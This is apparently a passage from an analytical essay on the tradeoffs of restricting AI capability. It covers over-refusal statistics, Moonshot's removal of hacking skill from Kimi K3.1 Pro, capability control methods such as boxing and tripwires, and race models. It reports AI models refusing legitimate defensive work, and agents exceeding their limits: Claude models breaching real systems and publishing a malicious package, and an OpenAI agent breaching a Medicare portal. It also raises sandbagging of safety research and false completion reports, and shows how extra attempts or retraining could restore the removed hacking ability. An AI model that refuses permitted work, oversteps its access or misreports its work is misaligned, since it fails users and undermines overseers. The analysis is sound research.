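| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Safety score |
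|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1% |
| SAVeR², no harmless prompts in training | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR², harmless prompts in training | 22.3% | 96.1% |

SAVeR² barely reduced reasoning performance, but it refused nearly five times as many harmless prompts as the original model. The main safety results appear to come from the version that refused 47.7% of these prompts, because the scores match. Adding harmless prompts to the training halved the refusals and lowered the safety score by three points, a tradeoff most users would probably accept. The test prompts are deliberately tricky, so a model that refuses 22% of them would refuse a far smaller share of ordinary requests.

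In some jobs, though, ordinary requests sound dangerous. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from a US competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three AI models refused 12.2% of them. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (closing off ways to break in) and 34.3% for analysing malicious software. No model refused to help read log files.

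Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Telling the models that the work was authorised seemed to backfire. They refused 21.8% of requests that included this claim, but 13.7% of the same requests with the claim removed. Attackers often pretend to have permission, so the models may have learned to associate such claims with attacks.

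These figures describe models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and current models may behave differently. Campbell and colleagues also counted vague or evasive answers as refusals, and only about one request in 20 contained the suspicious words. The result for system hardening is still a concern, because a defender under attack has little time to reword a question. Campbell and colleagues point out that an autonomous AI agent may not reword it at all, and could report the job as finished while the system is still exposed.

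### Kimi K3.1 Pro and deliberate limits

A model that refuses to help a defender has failed at something its developer wanted it to do, but sometimes the developer wants to remove the ability itself. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run or modify it. Moonshot had found that the model was getting better at breaking into software with more training, although nobody had set out to teach it that.

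*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company removed security-related material at two stages of training but kept general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, giving it three attempts to turn each flaw into a working attack. A version trained with the security material included succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version succeeded on 81%.

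The restriction doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still succeeds 81% of the time. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, scored 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot said it wanted to avoid extending what open models can do in cyberattacks, and by its own figures it succeeded. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so the restriction moved Kimi from above DeepSeek's model to below it.

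Leike's way of measuring a tax also shows how an attacker might get around such a limit. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, a fourth attempt would raise the success rate from 81% to about 89%, and a fifth to about 94%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less, but someone with enough computing power could recover part of the lost ability. Because the parameters are public, others could also retrain the model on the material Moonshot left out.

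The removal also hurts defenders, because security teams write test attacks to find out which flaws are dangerous and need fixing first. If a team used the model to examine 200 flaws a month and had the same success rates, the released version would leave 38 for people to examine by hand instead of 19. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations inspect old software that gets little attention. Those organisations are the least likely to have specialists to take over the work, so some flaws might stay unexamined. The hacking test doesn't show how much the removal affected defensive tasks such as analysing malicious software, which may depend on the same knowledge.

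Moonshot intended the 9.5-point loss, and a developer limiting a dangerous skill would ideally reduce that skill to zero. The loss is therefore not an alignment tax in the usual sense, which is useful ability that a developer would ideally keep when aligning a model. The tax here is any harm to general programming or to defence. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, close to the best commercial models. Calculating the tax would also require the score of the version that kept the security material.

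The developer's intention doesn't change the work left to humans. A security analyst has the same flaw to examine whether the model lost the skill by design, lost it by accident, or still has it and refuses to use it. Intention does matter when choosing a remedy, because better training can shrink an accidental loss without reducing safety, while restoring a skill the developer removed on purpose also restores the danger.

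### From lost points to human hours

A drop in a benchmark score does not measure harm. A model can lose 30 points on a mathematics contest, where wrong answers hurt nobody, without getting any worse at renewing prescriptions. Safety scores have the same weakness. One question that Huang and colleagues treat as harmful asks for a Spanish swear word, and refusing it protects hardly anyone. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) sensibly recommends measuring safety and usefulness together, but someone still has to work out how a lost point affects the people doing the job.

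The missing step is to find how many more tasks the model fails at in a particular workplace and how long people take to do them:

extra human hours = AI's tasks × rise in failure rate × hours per task

In the invented pharmacy, the AI handles 600 of the 1,000 daily orders, and a pharmacist needs six minutes per order. If new safety training makes the AI refuse 5% of its orders, all of them harmless, pharmacists have to handle 30 more orders a day, which takes three hours.

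The effect of those three hours on total risk depends on how busy the pharmacists already are. If they can do 800 orders a day, their load rises from 0.5 to 0.54 and total errors fall slightly, from 16 a day to 15.7, because they still have plenty of slack and an unhurried pharmacist is more accurate than the AI. If managers have cut capacity to 500 orders a day, the load rises from 0.8 to 0.86 and total errors increase from about 18.7 a day to 20.3.

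The pharmacy could instead use more computing by having the AI produce four answers for each of the most difficult 10% of its orders, or 60 orders. If a program can pick the best answer, this adds 30% to the computing and takes no staff time. If a pharmacist has to read all four answers at a minute and a half each, the 60 orders take six hours, as long as doing them by hand.

If the AI gives wrong answers to those 30 orders instead of refusing them, nobody knows which ones are wrong, so no work moves to the pharmacists and total errors rise from 16 a day to 46. To look for the mistakes, pharmacists would have to check all 600 of the AI's orders. At a minute and a half each, that would take 15 hours a day, five times as long as dealing with the refusals, not counting the time to correct the mistakes.

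## Strategic arguments: what weak AI prevents and what it leaves undone

Fifteen extra hours of checking a day is a serious burden for a pharmacy, but it would be a trivial one if it prevented a disaster that kills millions of people. This is the main reason some researchers want to limit AI even in work where it makes fewer errors than people do. They are concerned about C, the expected catastrophic loss in the model of total risk, and above all about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Few recommend pure minimal-capability deployment. Most would limit one particular aspect of AI, and their proposals differ in how much work they would leave to people.

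### Stunting and the other methods of capability control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of such limits in chapter 9 of *Superintelligence* (2014). Developers can try to make an AI want the right things, or they can practise "capability control" and limit what it is able to do. John Danaher's summary for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, describes four methods of capability control:

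- Boxing cuts the system off from the outside world. In the extreme case, it can only answer typed questions with "yes" or "no".
- Incentive methods make cooperation pay. For example, developers might build an AI that values certain secret codes, hand them over one at a time, and destroy the rest if it misbehaves.
- Stunting weakens the system itself with slow hardware, little memory or a narrow range of data.
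- Tripwires are tests that shut a project down if the system tries to escape or gains an ability too quickly.

Stunting is the capability control method closest to minimal-capability deployment, and Bostrom saw a dilemma in it. If developers stunt an AI too much, it is just another piece of dumb software, but if they stunt it too little, it may be clever enough to overcome its handicaps. Limiting its data may not help, because a superintelligent system that had only seen facts about peptide chemistry might still work out a good deal about the rest of the world. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, compares capability control to slowing down AI research, since both give people time to find a better solution but don't solve the problem themselves. Bostrom also regarded capability control as a temporary measure.

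The dilemma assumes that more useful AI is also more dangerous, which is often untrue of narrow systems. The AI in the MASAI trial helped radiologists find more breast cancers, but it can only score mammograms and mark suspicious areas. The dilemma is harder to avoid with general-purpose agents, because an AI that is good at programming also tends to be good at breaking into software, as Moonshot found with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

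### Tool AI, bounded services and Scientist AI

Other writers have tried to avoid the dilemma by limiting something other than AI's intelligence. In a 2012 essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents. Google Maps is a tool. It calculates and displays the best route, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would act on its own conclusion. Karnofsky thought that a very powerful AI could work like Google Maps, and that people worried about AI had paid too little attention to this option.

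In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), the engineer Eric Drexler explored how people might safely use superintelligent problem-solving, partly by controlling how much a system knows. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed dividing work among a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, budget and deadline. One service might translate documents and another design circuits. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, but no single system would need long-term goals of its own.

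Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would give uncertainty estimates, and neither would have goals in the world. The system could serve as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent. When the agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that it causes harm, and software would block the action if that probability was too high.

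| Proposal | What it limits | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stunting | General ability | Most difficult work |
| Tool AI | Acting on conclusions | Judge each recommendation and carry it out |
| Bounded services | The scope, budget and duration of each task | Set the tasks and combine the results |
| Scientist AI | Goals and planning | Decide what to ask and act on the answers, or supervise agents that do |

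Tool AI removes fewer skills than stunting, but a person must decide whether to take each action it recommends. Its safety therefore depends on how well people judge recommendations, and both Anthropic's testers and the nurses given misleading estimates did this badly. Bainbridge's doubts about such judgements apply even more strongly to a superintelligent adviser. Scientist AI is partly a response to this problem, because its guardrail would do some of the checking. But the guardrail must estimate harm accurately, and if it misjudged an unfamiliar danger, it would repeat the error for every agent it supervises.

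### The argument for accepting more human error

The case for restriction doesn't require AI to be worse than people at ordinary work. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A sufficiently capable AI could cause a catastrophe from which people never recover, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control.
2. Societies survive ordinary errors and learn from them, but nobody gets to learn from extinction.
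3. Developers can't yet tell reliably which capable systems are safe, because a system might behave well in tests and badly later.
4. A system without the necessary abilities or permissions can't cause such a catastrophe, whatever its goals are.
5. Restriction therefore lowers total risk even if it leads to many more human errors.

The numbers can make this argument very persuasive. Suppose a worldwide restriction causes 10,000 extra deaths a year from human error and delay, and the catastrophe it guards against would kill all 8 billion people. The restriction lowers expected deaths if it reduces the annual chance of that catastrophe by more than 1 in 800,000. Someone who thinks the chance is near 1% a year will give the 10,000 deaths little weight. But the same reasoning could justify almost any restriction, because nobody can measure such a small change in probability.

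Two incidents in 2026 support the third step. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had given the models internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious package in a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had dismissed signs that the systems were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

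In the other incident, in June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor.

In both cases, capable agents exceeded limits that people had intended for them, in ways that a much weaker model could not have managed. The cases are much weaker evidence for the first step, since neither came close to a catastrophe. Anthropic's tests also relied on isolation from the internet, which failed because of a mistake, presumably a human one. People have to design, configure and maintain the limits on AI, and they make errors in that work too.

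### Dangers that grow while AI stays weak

A world that never builds superintelligence still faces nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats to its survival. Bostrom distinguishes between "state risks" and "step risks" (also called transition risks). A state risk accumulates for as long as people remain in a given situation. A large asteroid, for example, is more likely to hit the Earth by 2100 than by 2050. A step risk comes from making a change, such as launching the first superintelligent AI, and waiting doesn't add to it. Keeping AI weak avoids a step risk but prolongs exposure to state risks, which a safe superintelligence might have reduced.

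A small calculation shows how the two combine. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, puts existential risk from sources other than AI at about 0.1% a year, or 10% over a century. Suppose that launching superintelligence today would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, that safety research steadily lowers that risk, and that a successful launch would end the risks from all other sources. The 10% launch risk is an invented figure.

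| Years of waiting | Risk of another catastrophe while waiting | Total risk if launch risk falls by 10% a year | Total risk if launch risk falls by 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 4.4% | 9.1% |
| 22 | 2.2% | 3.1% | 8.4% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 10.7% |

If safety research makes fast progress, waiting 22 years cuts total risk by more than two-thirds, which is about the best result possible. After that, each year of waiting adds more risk than it removes. Waiting a century is nearly as dangerous as launching today, or more dangerous if progress is slow. If people never launch, the other dangers add up to a 50% risk of catastrophe after about 690 years.

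This is a good objection to permanent restriction but a poor one to restriction for a decade or two, which lowers the total risk in both columns. Carlsmith similarly argues that waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk from AI by more than it adds from everything else, and he expects this to hold for at least a few years. He also criticises people who would lift a restriction only after a formal proof of safety, because the other risks continue in the meantime.

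If the background risk is 0.5% a year instead of 0.1%, the best wait in the fast-progress case falls from 22 years to between seven and eight. Weak AI could raise or lower this risk, for example by helping terrorists design a pathogen or helping health agencies detect one. The table also generously assumes that superintelligence would end every other danger. Carlsmith would not be surprised if the first years after a successful launch were still dangerous.

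Damon Binder studied the same tradeoff more formally in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), and was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to accept. He stresses that any such figure is very speculative. He adds that people who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk, so better safety techniques may just encourage them to launch AGI sooner.

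### The price of delay in lives

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

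His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, everyone has the annual death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. At that level of risk, the average is 42 years, but it comes from a 97% chance of dying at once and a 3% chance of living for more than 1,000 years. Bostrom recognises that few people would accept even a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and losing it. Later versions of his model include this aversion to risk, which lengthens the best waiting time somewhat but doesn't change the overall pattern.

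The choice is usually about when to launch, and Bostrom has a formula for that too. Let m0 be the annual death rate now (1/40) and m1 the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe continuously at a rate r, people should wait until that risk has fallen to:

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

Above this level, another year of research saves more expected years of life than that year's ordinary deaths take away. The table shows the formula's results for two starting levels of risk.

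| Annual fall in launch risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits are justified when safety research advances at a moderate pace. If research makes almost no progress, waiting makes little sense, because people die in the meantime for almost no gain. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough.

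Bostrom also expects safety researchers to learn fastest in the months after a superintelligent system exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because they can then test the system itself and use it to help them. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards such a system and pausing just before deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Minimal-capability deployment would do nearly the opposite, since it holds AI back early and never reaches the stage when he thinks a pause is most valuable.

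Carlsmith considers it a glaring moral omission to ignore future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction but little from a delay. He also disputes Bostrom's figure of 1/40, which implies that 2.5% of people die each year. The actual figure is about 60 million out of 8 billion, or 0.75%. Putting 0.75% into the formula raises the wait from 9.4 years to about 20 when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Carlsmith's rate is more accurate for the next few years, but if it stayed constant people would live for another 133 years on average, so it understates how many people would die during a very long delay.

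The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the whole approach of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In *Full speed ahead*, he treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's claim is more limited. The paper endorses no particular policy, and in the forum version he warns that it leaves out important factors that would bear on the best timeline.

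For minimal-capability deployment, the paper's most useful point may be that falling death rates make delay less dangerous. If people expected medicine to cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would expose them to no more risk of death than a delay of less than ten years does now. A restriction that still lets AI do medical research could therefore reduce the risk from its own delay, though Bostrom thinks clinical trials would delay large gains. A restriction that also takes capable AI away from medical researchers would leave the risk of waiting as high as it is today.

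### Losing AI's help with safety and defence

Restricting AI can also shift safety research onto humans. Carlsmith argues in *AI for AI safety* (2025) that AI could soon do much of this research, and that giving up its help would be extremely foolish on present evidence. AI models already screen for dangerous requests, check other models' written reasoning for signs of cheating, and help researchers label what goes on inside a model. More capable models could propose and run whole experiments.

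Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, AI helps developers build more capable AI, which helps them build still more capable AI. In the other, AI helps people make AI safe, which lets them safely use better AI for further safety work. If AI is used only in the first loop, capability will probably advance faster than safety. Stopping both loops everywhere would avoid this, but a restriction that applied only to careful organisations might stop the safety loop while the capability loop continued elsewhere.

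A restriction can give people more time but make each year of it reduce launch risk by less. The earlier table of waiting times gives an idea of how much this could matter. If launch risk falls by 10% a year with AI's help and by 2% without it, losing that help raises the total risk after a 22-year wait from 3.1% to 8.4%.

Defence against attacks has the same problem. Carlsmith suggests that AI could make the world's software much harder to break into, particularly if it can prove that large amounts of code are secure. It could also look for AI systems operating without permission, and help develop cheap diagnostic tests and better vaccines against engineered diseases. People already do some of this work, but there are too few of them. The flaws that a weaker model leaves for security teams to examine by hand stay open until someone fixes them, and an attacker with a better model may find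 them first.

Carlsmith acknowledges three serious problems with using AI for safety research. People may be unable to tell whether the research is any good. A power-seeking AI may deliberately do worse at safety research than at other work. And an AI capable enough to help a great deal may also be capable enough to take control. For reasons like these, leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, have argued that people should pause work on aligning AI and first find ways to enhance human intelligence. Carlsmith doubts there would be time, since he expects enhancing biological brains to take more than a decade.

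If the objections are right, restricting AI does little harm to safety research, because AI's help was never safe to use. Carlsmith responds that developers should aim for a "sweet spot", a level at which AI can radically improve safety work but can't disempower humanity, given the safeguards around it. He isn't sure that such a level exists or that developers could stay there for long. If it does exist, it is the best place to stop and use the time for safety work. Stopping there would still restrict capability, but much less than using only the least capable AI that will do the job.

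One compromise is to deploy only weak AI in hospitals, offices and factories while letting safety researchers use strong AI under guard. This would keep much of strong AI's help, but the strongest systems would still exist, and their guards would have to avoid the kind of mistake that connected Claude to the internet. The approach also carries a risk similar to deskilling. Carlsmith warns that if people delegate too much safety work, even to well-behaved AI, they could come to understand that work less well and might then be less able to control later systems.

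Carlsmith regards tool AI as a temporary stage on the way to safe superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes giving up systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and relying on tools for most of the benefits. Carlsmith agrees that narrower or less independent systems could provide many of these benefits, but he expects people to lose more than Aguirre hopes. He thinks that if people never moved beyond tools, the lost benefits could themselves amount to a catastrophe.

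### Resilience without superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar view of restriction from the opposite assumption. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they reject a sudden jump to superintelligence and expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They argue that policies that keep powerful AI within a few organisations make society more fragile, because everyone then depends on those organisations making no mistakes. They prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from failures and recover, wherever the failures begin.

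Narayanan and Kapoor use software security as an example. When programs that search automatically for flaws became available, attackers could use them, but developers could also use them to find and fix flaws before release. Narayanan and Kapoor think the defenders gained more. They also expect people to keep control of AI through audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic shutdown, without approving each action. Some of these are capability restrictions, but they are tailored to the system's job and do not limit its general ability.

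The obvious objection is that resilience can help a hospital restore its records after a ransomware attack, but it can't help people recover from extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk speculative and argue that restrictions designed to prevent it can worsen dangers that are more likely. Their argument is strong where a failure is local and reversible, but much weaker where an AI could gain control of systems that people need in order to respond.

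Resilience also takes staff time. Hillel Yaffe got through its ransomware attack partly because managers could postpone operations and send patients elsewhere. If a restriction has already used up everyone's spare capacity, even a moderate shock can do great damage. Ordinary overload can therefore contribute to a catastrophe, although the argument for restriction treats the two as separate.

### Three premises that decide the matter

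Most of these disagreements come down to how large the tail risk is, how much of it a restriction removes, and whether the displaced work was protecting people from other catastrophes. The break-even condition can include all three. A restriction lowers expected deaths if:

p × f × L > H + d × L

p is the annual chance of an AI catastrophe, and f is the share of that chance the restriction removes. L is the number of people a catastrophe would kill, and H is the number of extra deaths each year from ordinary human error and delay. The new term, d, is the rise in the annual chance of other catastrophes because AI no longer helps prevent them. The table again uses invented figures, with L at 8 billion and H at 10,000.

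| Annual chance of AI catastrophe (p) | Share removed (f) | Rise in other catastrophic risk (d) | Expected deaths avoided each year | Expected deaths added each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | All | None | 800 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Half | None | 4,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Half | 1 in 10,000 | 4,000,000 | 810,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | One-twentieth | 1 in 10,000 | 400,000 | 810,000 |

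Ordinary human error determines the result only in the top row, where the tail risk is tiny. In the other rows, the result depends almost entirely on how much protection the restriction adds and how much it removes. A rise of 1 in 10,000 is only a tenth of the background risk Carlsmith assumes, but it is enough to make a weakly effective restriction harmful. The people who fear AI most therefore have the strongest reason to ask how a restriction affects safety research and defence.

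Existing records cannot settle the size of p, but engineers can say something useful about f because it depends on the design of the restriction. Withdrawing one dangerous permission may remove much of the risk while shifting little work onto humans, as in the pharmacy example. A general cap on ability closes more routes to disaster, including ones nobody has thought of, but it also shifts more of the protective work onto humans.

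People could measure part of d now. A security team that uses a strong model in some months and a weaker one in others could record how many serious flaws stay open, and for how long, with each. A safety research group could make the same comparison with its experiments. These comparisons would show how much protective work stops without the stronger model, though not the probability of a catastrophe.

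## Strategic arguments: whether limits on AI last

A restriction protects people only while it stays in force. In the example with fast safety research, total risk was lowest if people waited 22 years before launching superintelligence. If a limit has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it has only about a 10% chance of lasting that long. Even at 5% a year, its chance is only about one in three. By the time a limit collapses, people have already borne years of extra human error and delay.

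A limit is stable if the people it binds keep to it even when they could gain by dropping it. Washington's Metrorail kept manual driving for 15 years, although automatic trains turned out to be faster and cheaper to run. But Metrorail had no rival subway that could take its passengers, while companies and countries that limit their AI usually have rivals.

### Competition and the race to be first

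Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separates three ways one AI system can lose to another: it may do the job less well (performance), cost more to build or run (cost), or arrive too late (date). Minimal-capability deployment avoids the date problem because weak AI already exists. But it performs worse by design, and often costs more too, because people have to do the work that the AI doesn't.

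How much this matters depends on the kind of competition. If one project could improve its AI very quickly and gain decisive power, the completion date would matter most. A system twice as capable at half the price would still lose if it took 100 days longer to build. If AI spread through the economy over decades, cost and performance would decide which systems became common. In a long struggle between a few powerful factions, leaders would want the most capable AI advisers and care little about the price. Kokotajlo adds that competitors may gain very little by sacrificing things people value, in which case a careful developer would lose out only if competition were extremely intense.

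*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random skill level between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its skill minus its safety level. The fastest team builds the AI, which avoids disaster with probability s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The "enmity", e, is 1 if a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

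Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it holds back, its payoff is (1 − e)s. It therefore holds back only if:

s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can take only limited safety precautions without risking its lead. With a lead of 0.3 and total enmity between rivals, the winning AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 40%.

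If none of the n teams knows any team's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(n·e), capped at 1. The table shows the average chance of disaster with total enmity.

| Range of skill (μ) | Two teams, no information | Two teams, full information | Five teams, no information | Five teams, full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0% | 42% | 60% | 67% |
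| 4 | 0% | 23% | 20% | 45% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous, and it is safer when skill matters more than skimping on safety. Surprisingly, information also makes it more dangerous, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has a stronger reason to cut safety. But the teams in this model can't make an agreement or inspect each other, so they can't use the information to make the race safer. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down, but if alignment took no extra time or resources, teams wouldn't have to choose between safety and winning.

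Competition can also raise standards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that when new staff tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, the rivals become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this a cool dynamic but points out that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do so. Amodei bases his account on recruiting experience rather than data. He is also describing practices that a company can adopt without falling behind, whereas a company that deployed only weak AI would fall behind.

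### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tool AI would be hard to sustain even if developers preferred it. If a person must approve every step, the system works at the person's speed, and a competitor can do better by letting its AI act without approval. Gwern also argued that agents learn better. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run or how long to work on a problem gets more from the same computing power than one that processes whatever people give it. A ban on agents would therefore make AI somewhat less intelligent as well as slower.

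Anthropic's business customers produced about 25% more code changes after adopting automated approval, which supports the point about speed. The point about learning leaves more room for compromise, because many of the useful choices, such as which part of a document to read next, have no effect outside the system. Developers could allow those and still require permission for payments, messages or changes to other people's computers. Gwern's argument explains why people will want agents, but it doesn't rule out a regulator forbidding them in a particular job.

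### Spending safety gains on capability

Safety research can make a limit on AI capability harder to maintain. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled the benefit. Most later studies found that this effect, which economists call risk compensation, offset only part of the benefit. Similarly, an AI developer with a better safety method may use it to release a more capable model instead of making the current one safer.

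Suppose the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is exp(−C/S), where C is capability and S is the amount of safety work. If there is no catastrophe, the developer gets C + 1, where 1 is the value of life without AI. When S is above 1, the developer's best choice is C = S − 1, so each extra unit of safety work leads the developer to add one unit of capability.

| Safety work (S) | Capability the developer chooses | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe if capability can't exceed 0.1 |
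|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 9 | 59% | 1.0% |

Without a limit, more safety work makes this developer more dangerous, because it makes a technology that was too risky to use just safe enough to be tempting. The same work reduces the risk from 4.9% to 1.0% if there is a limit. This is a good argument for some limit, since a limit keeps the developer from turning safety gains into extra capability.

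The model's result is extreme because it assumes that the developer values each further gain in capability equally. Early safety improvements in aviation probably led to more deaths by making air travel possible, since nobody would have bought a ticket on the Wright brothers' first aircraft. But after that, airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly, and further safety work made flights much safer. AI will follow the same path only if the benefits of extra capability level off.

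### Getting round a limit

A limit can also remain officially in force while people secretly break it. Microsoft and LinkedIn surveyed 31,000 people in 31 countries in 2024 and found that 78% of those who used AI at work brought their own tools. A 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees who used AI admitted to breaking company rules with it, for example by uploading sensitive information to public tools, and 57% had hidden their AI use. These surveys are now old for a fast-moving subject. They also don't show how much a new ban would increase secret use, because some employers had no rules and others already allowed some AI.

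In the invented pharmacy, cutting the AI from 600 tasks a day to 300 raised the total from 16 errors to about 21. Secret AI use could reduce that total. Suppose the pharmacists secretly give 150 of the displaced tasks to a chatbot that is wrong 4% of the time, twice as often as the hospital's AI, and that this takes them almost no time. The total falls to 17.5. It would exceed 21 only if the chatbot were wrong more than about 6.4% of the time. The busiest staff therefore have the strongest reason to break the rule, and the hospital may conclude from its shorter queues that the restriction is working. Because the hospital doesn't know about the chatbot, it can't correct a mistake that the chatbot keeps repeating.

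Governments have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Italians used VPNs to get around the ChatGPT ban, and people can keep running an open-weight model after its developer withdraws it. General-purpose tools are the easiest to replace. A pharmacist can ask a private chatbot a question but can't give it access to the hospital's ordering system, so limits on permissions are harder to evade than limits on advice.

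### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the US Department of War, as the defence department now calls itself, from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. When Anthropic refused to drop those terms, the department banned Claude.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025, the Department of War asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance, because it thought that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law did not address. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called these concerns understandable, but said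 that the department had many other suppliers, who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree, and it refused on 26 February.

On 3 March, Hegseth determined that Claude was a supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove it within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

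Some of Claude's work then moved to people. Reuters' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude, but military users say*, published on 19 March, quotes one unnamed official who said staff were in some cases searching large datasets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel. This is reasonable evidence that a ban on a modern AI system shifted work onto people in at least a few offices. One anonymous remark, 13 days after the removal order, can't show how many offices did this or for how long, and it doesn't mention errors or harm. Reuters also spoke mainly to people who disliked the ban, some of whom were delaying compliance in the hope that the two sides would settle.

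Most of the work seems to have moved to other AI systems. OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of the designation, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. A source close to the contractor Palantir told the magazine that swapping the models was simple, but staff had to learn the new model's weaknesses. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that automation bias would be slightly worse at first. Staff who had learned to look for Claude's mistakes might miss the different mistakes its replacement makes.

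Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that the change had "been great" and that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so his account is no more neutral than the complaints in March. Another official told Vincent that work taking four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. The official's complaint was that the department's own platform did not allow AI agents or access to email, so the ban did not necessarily cause the gap. The complaint is an example of the pressure towards agents that Gwern described.

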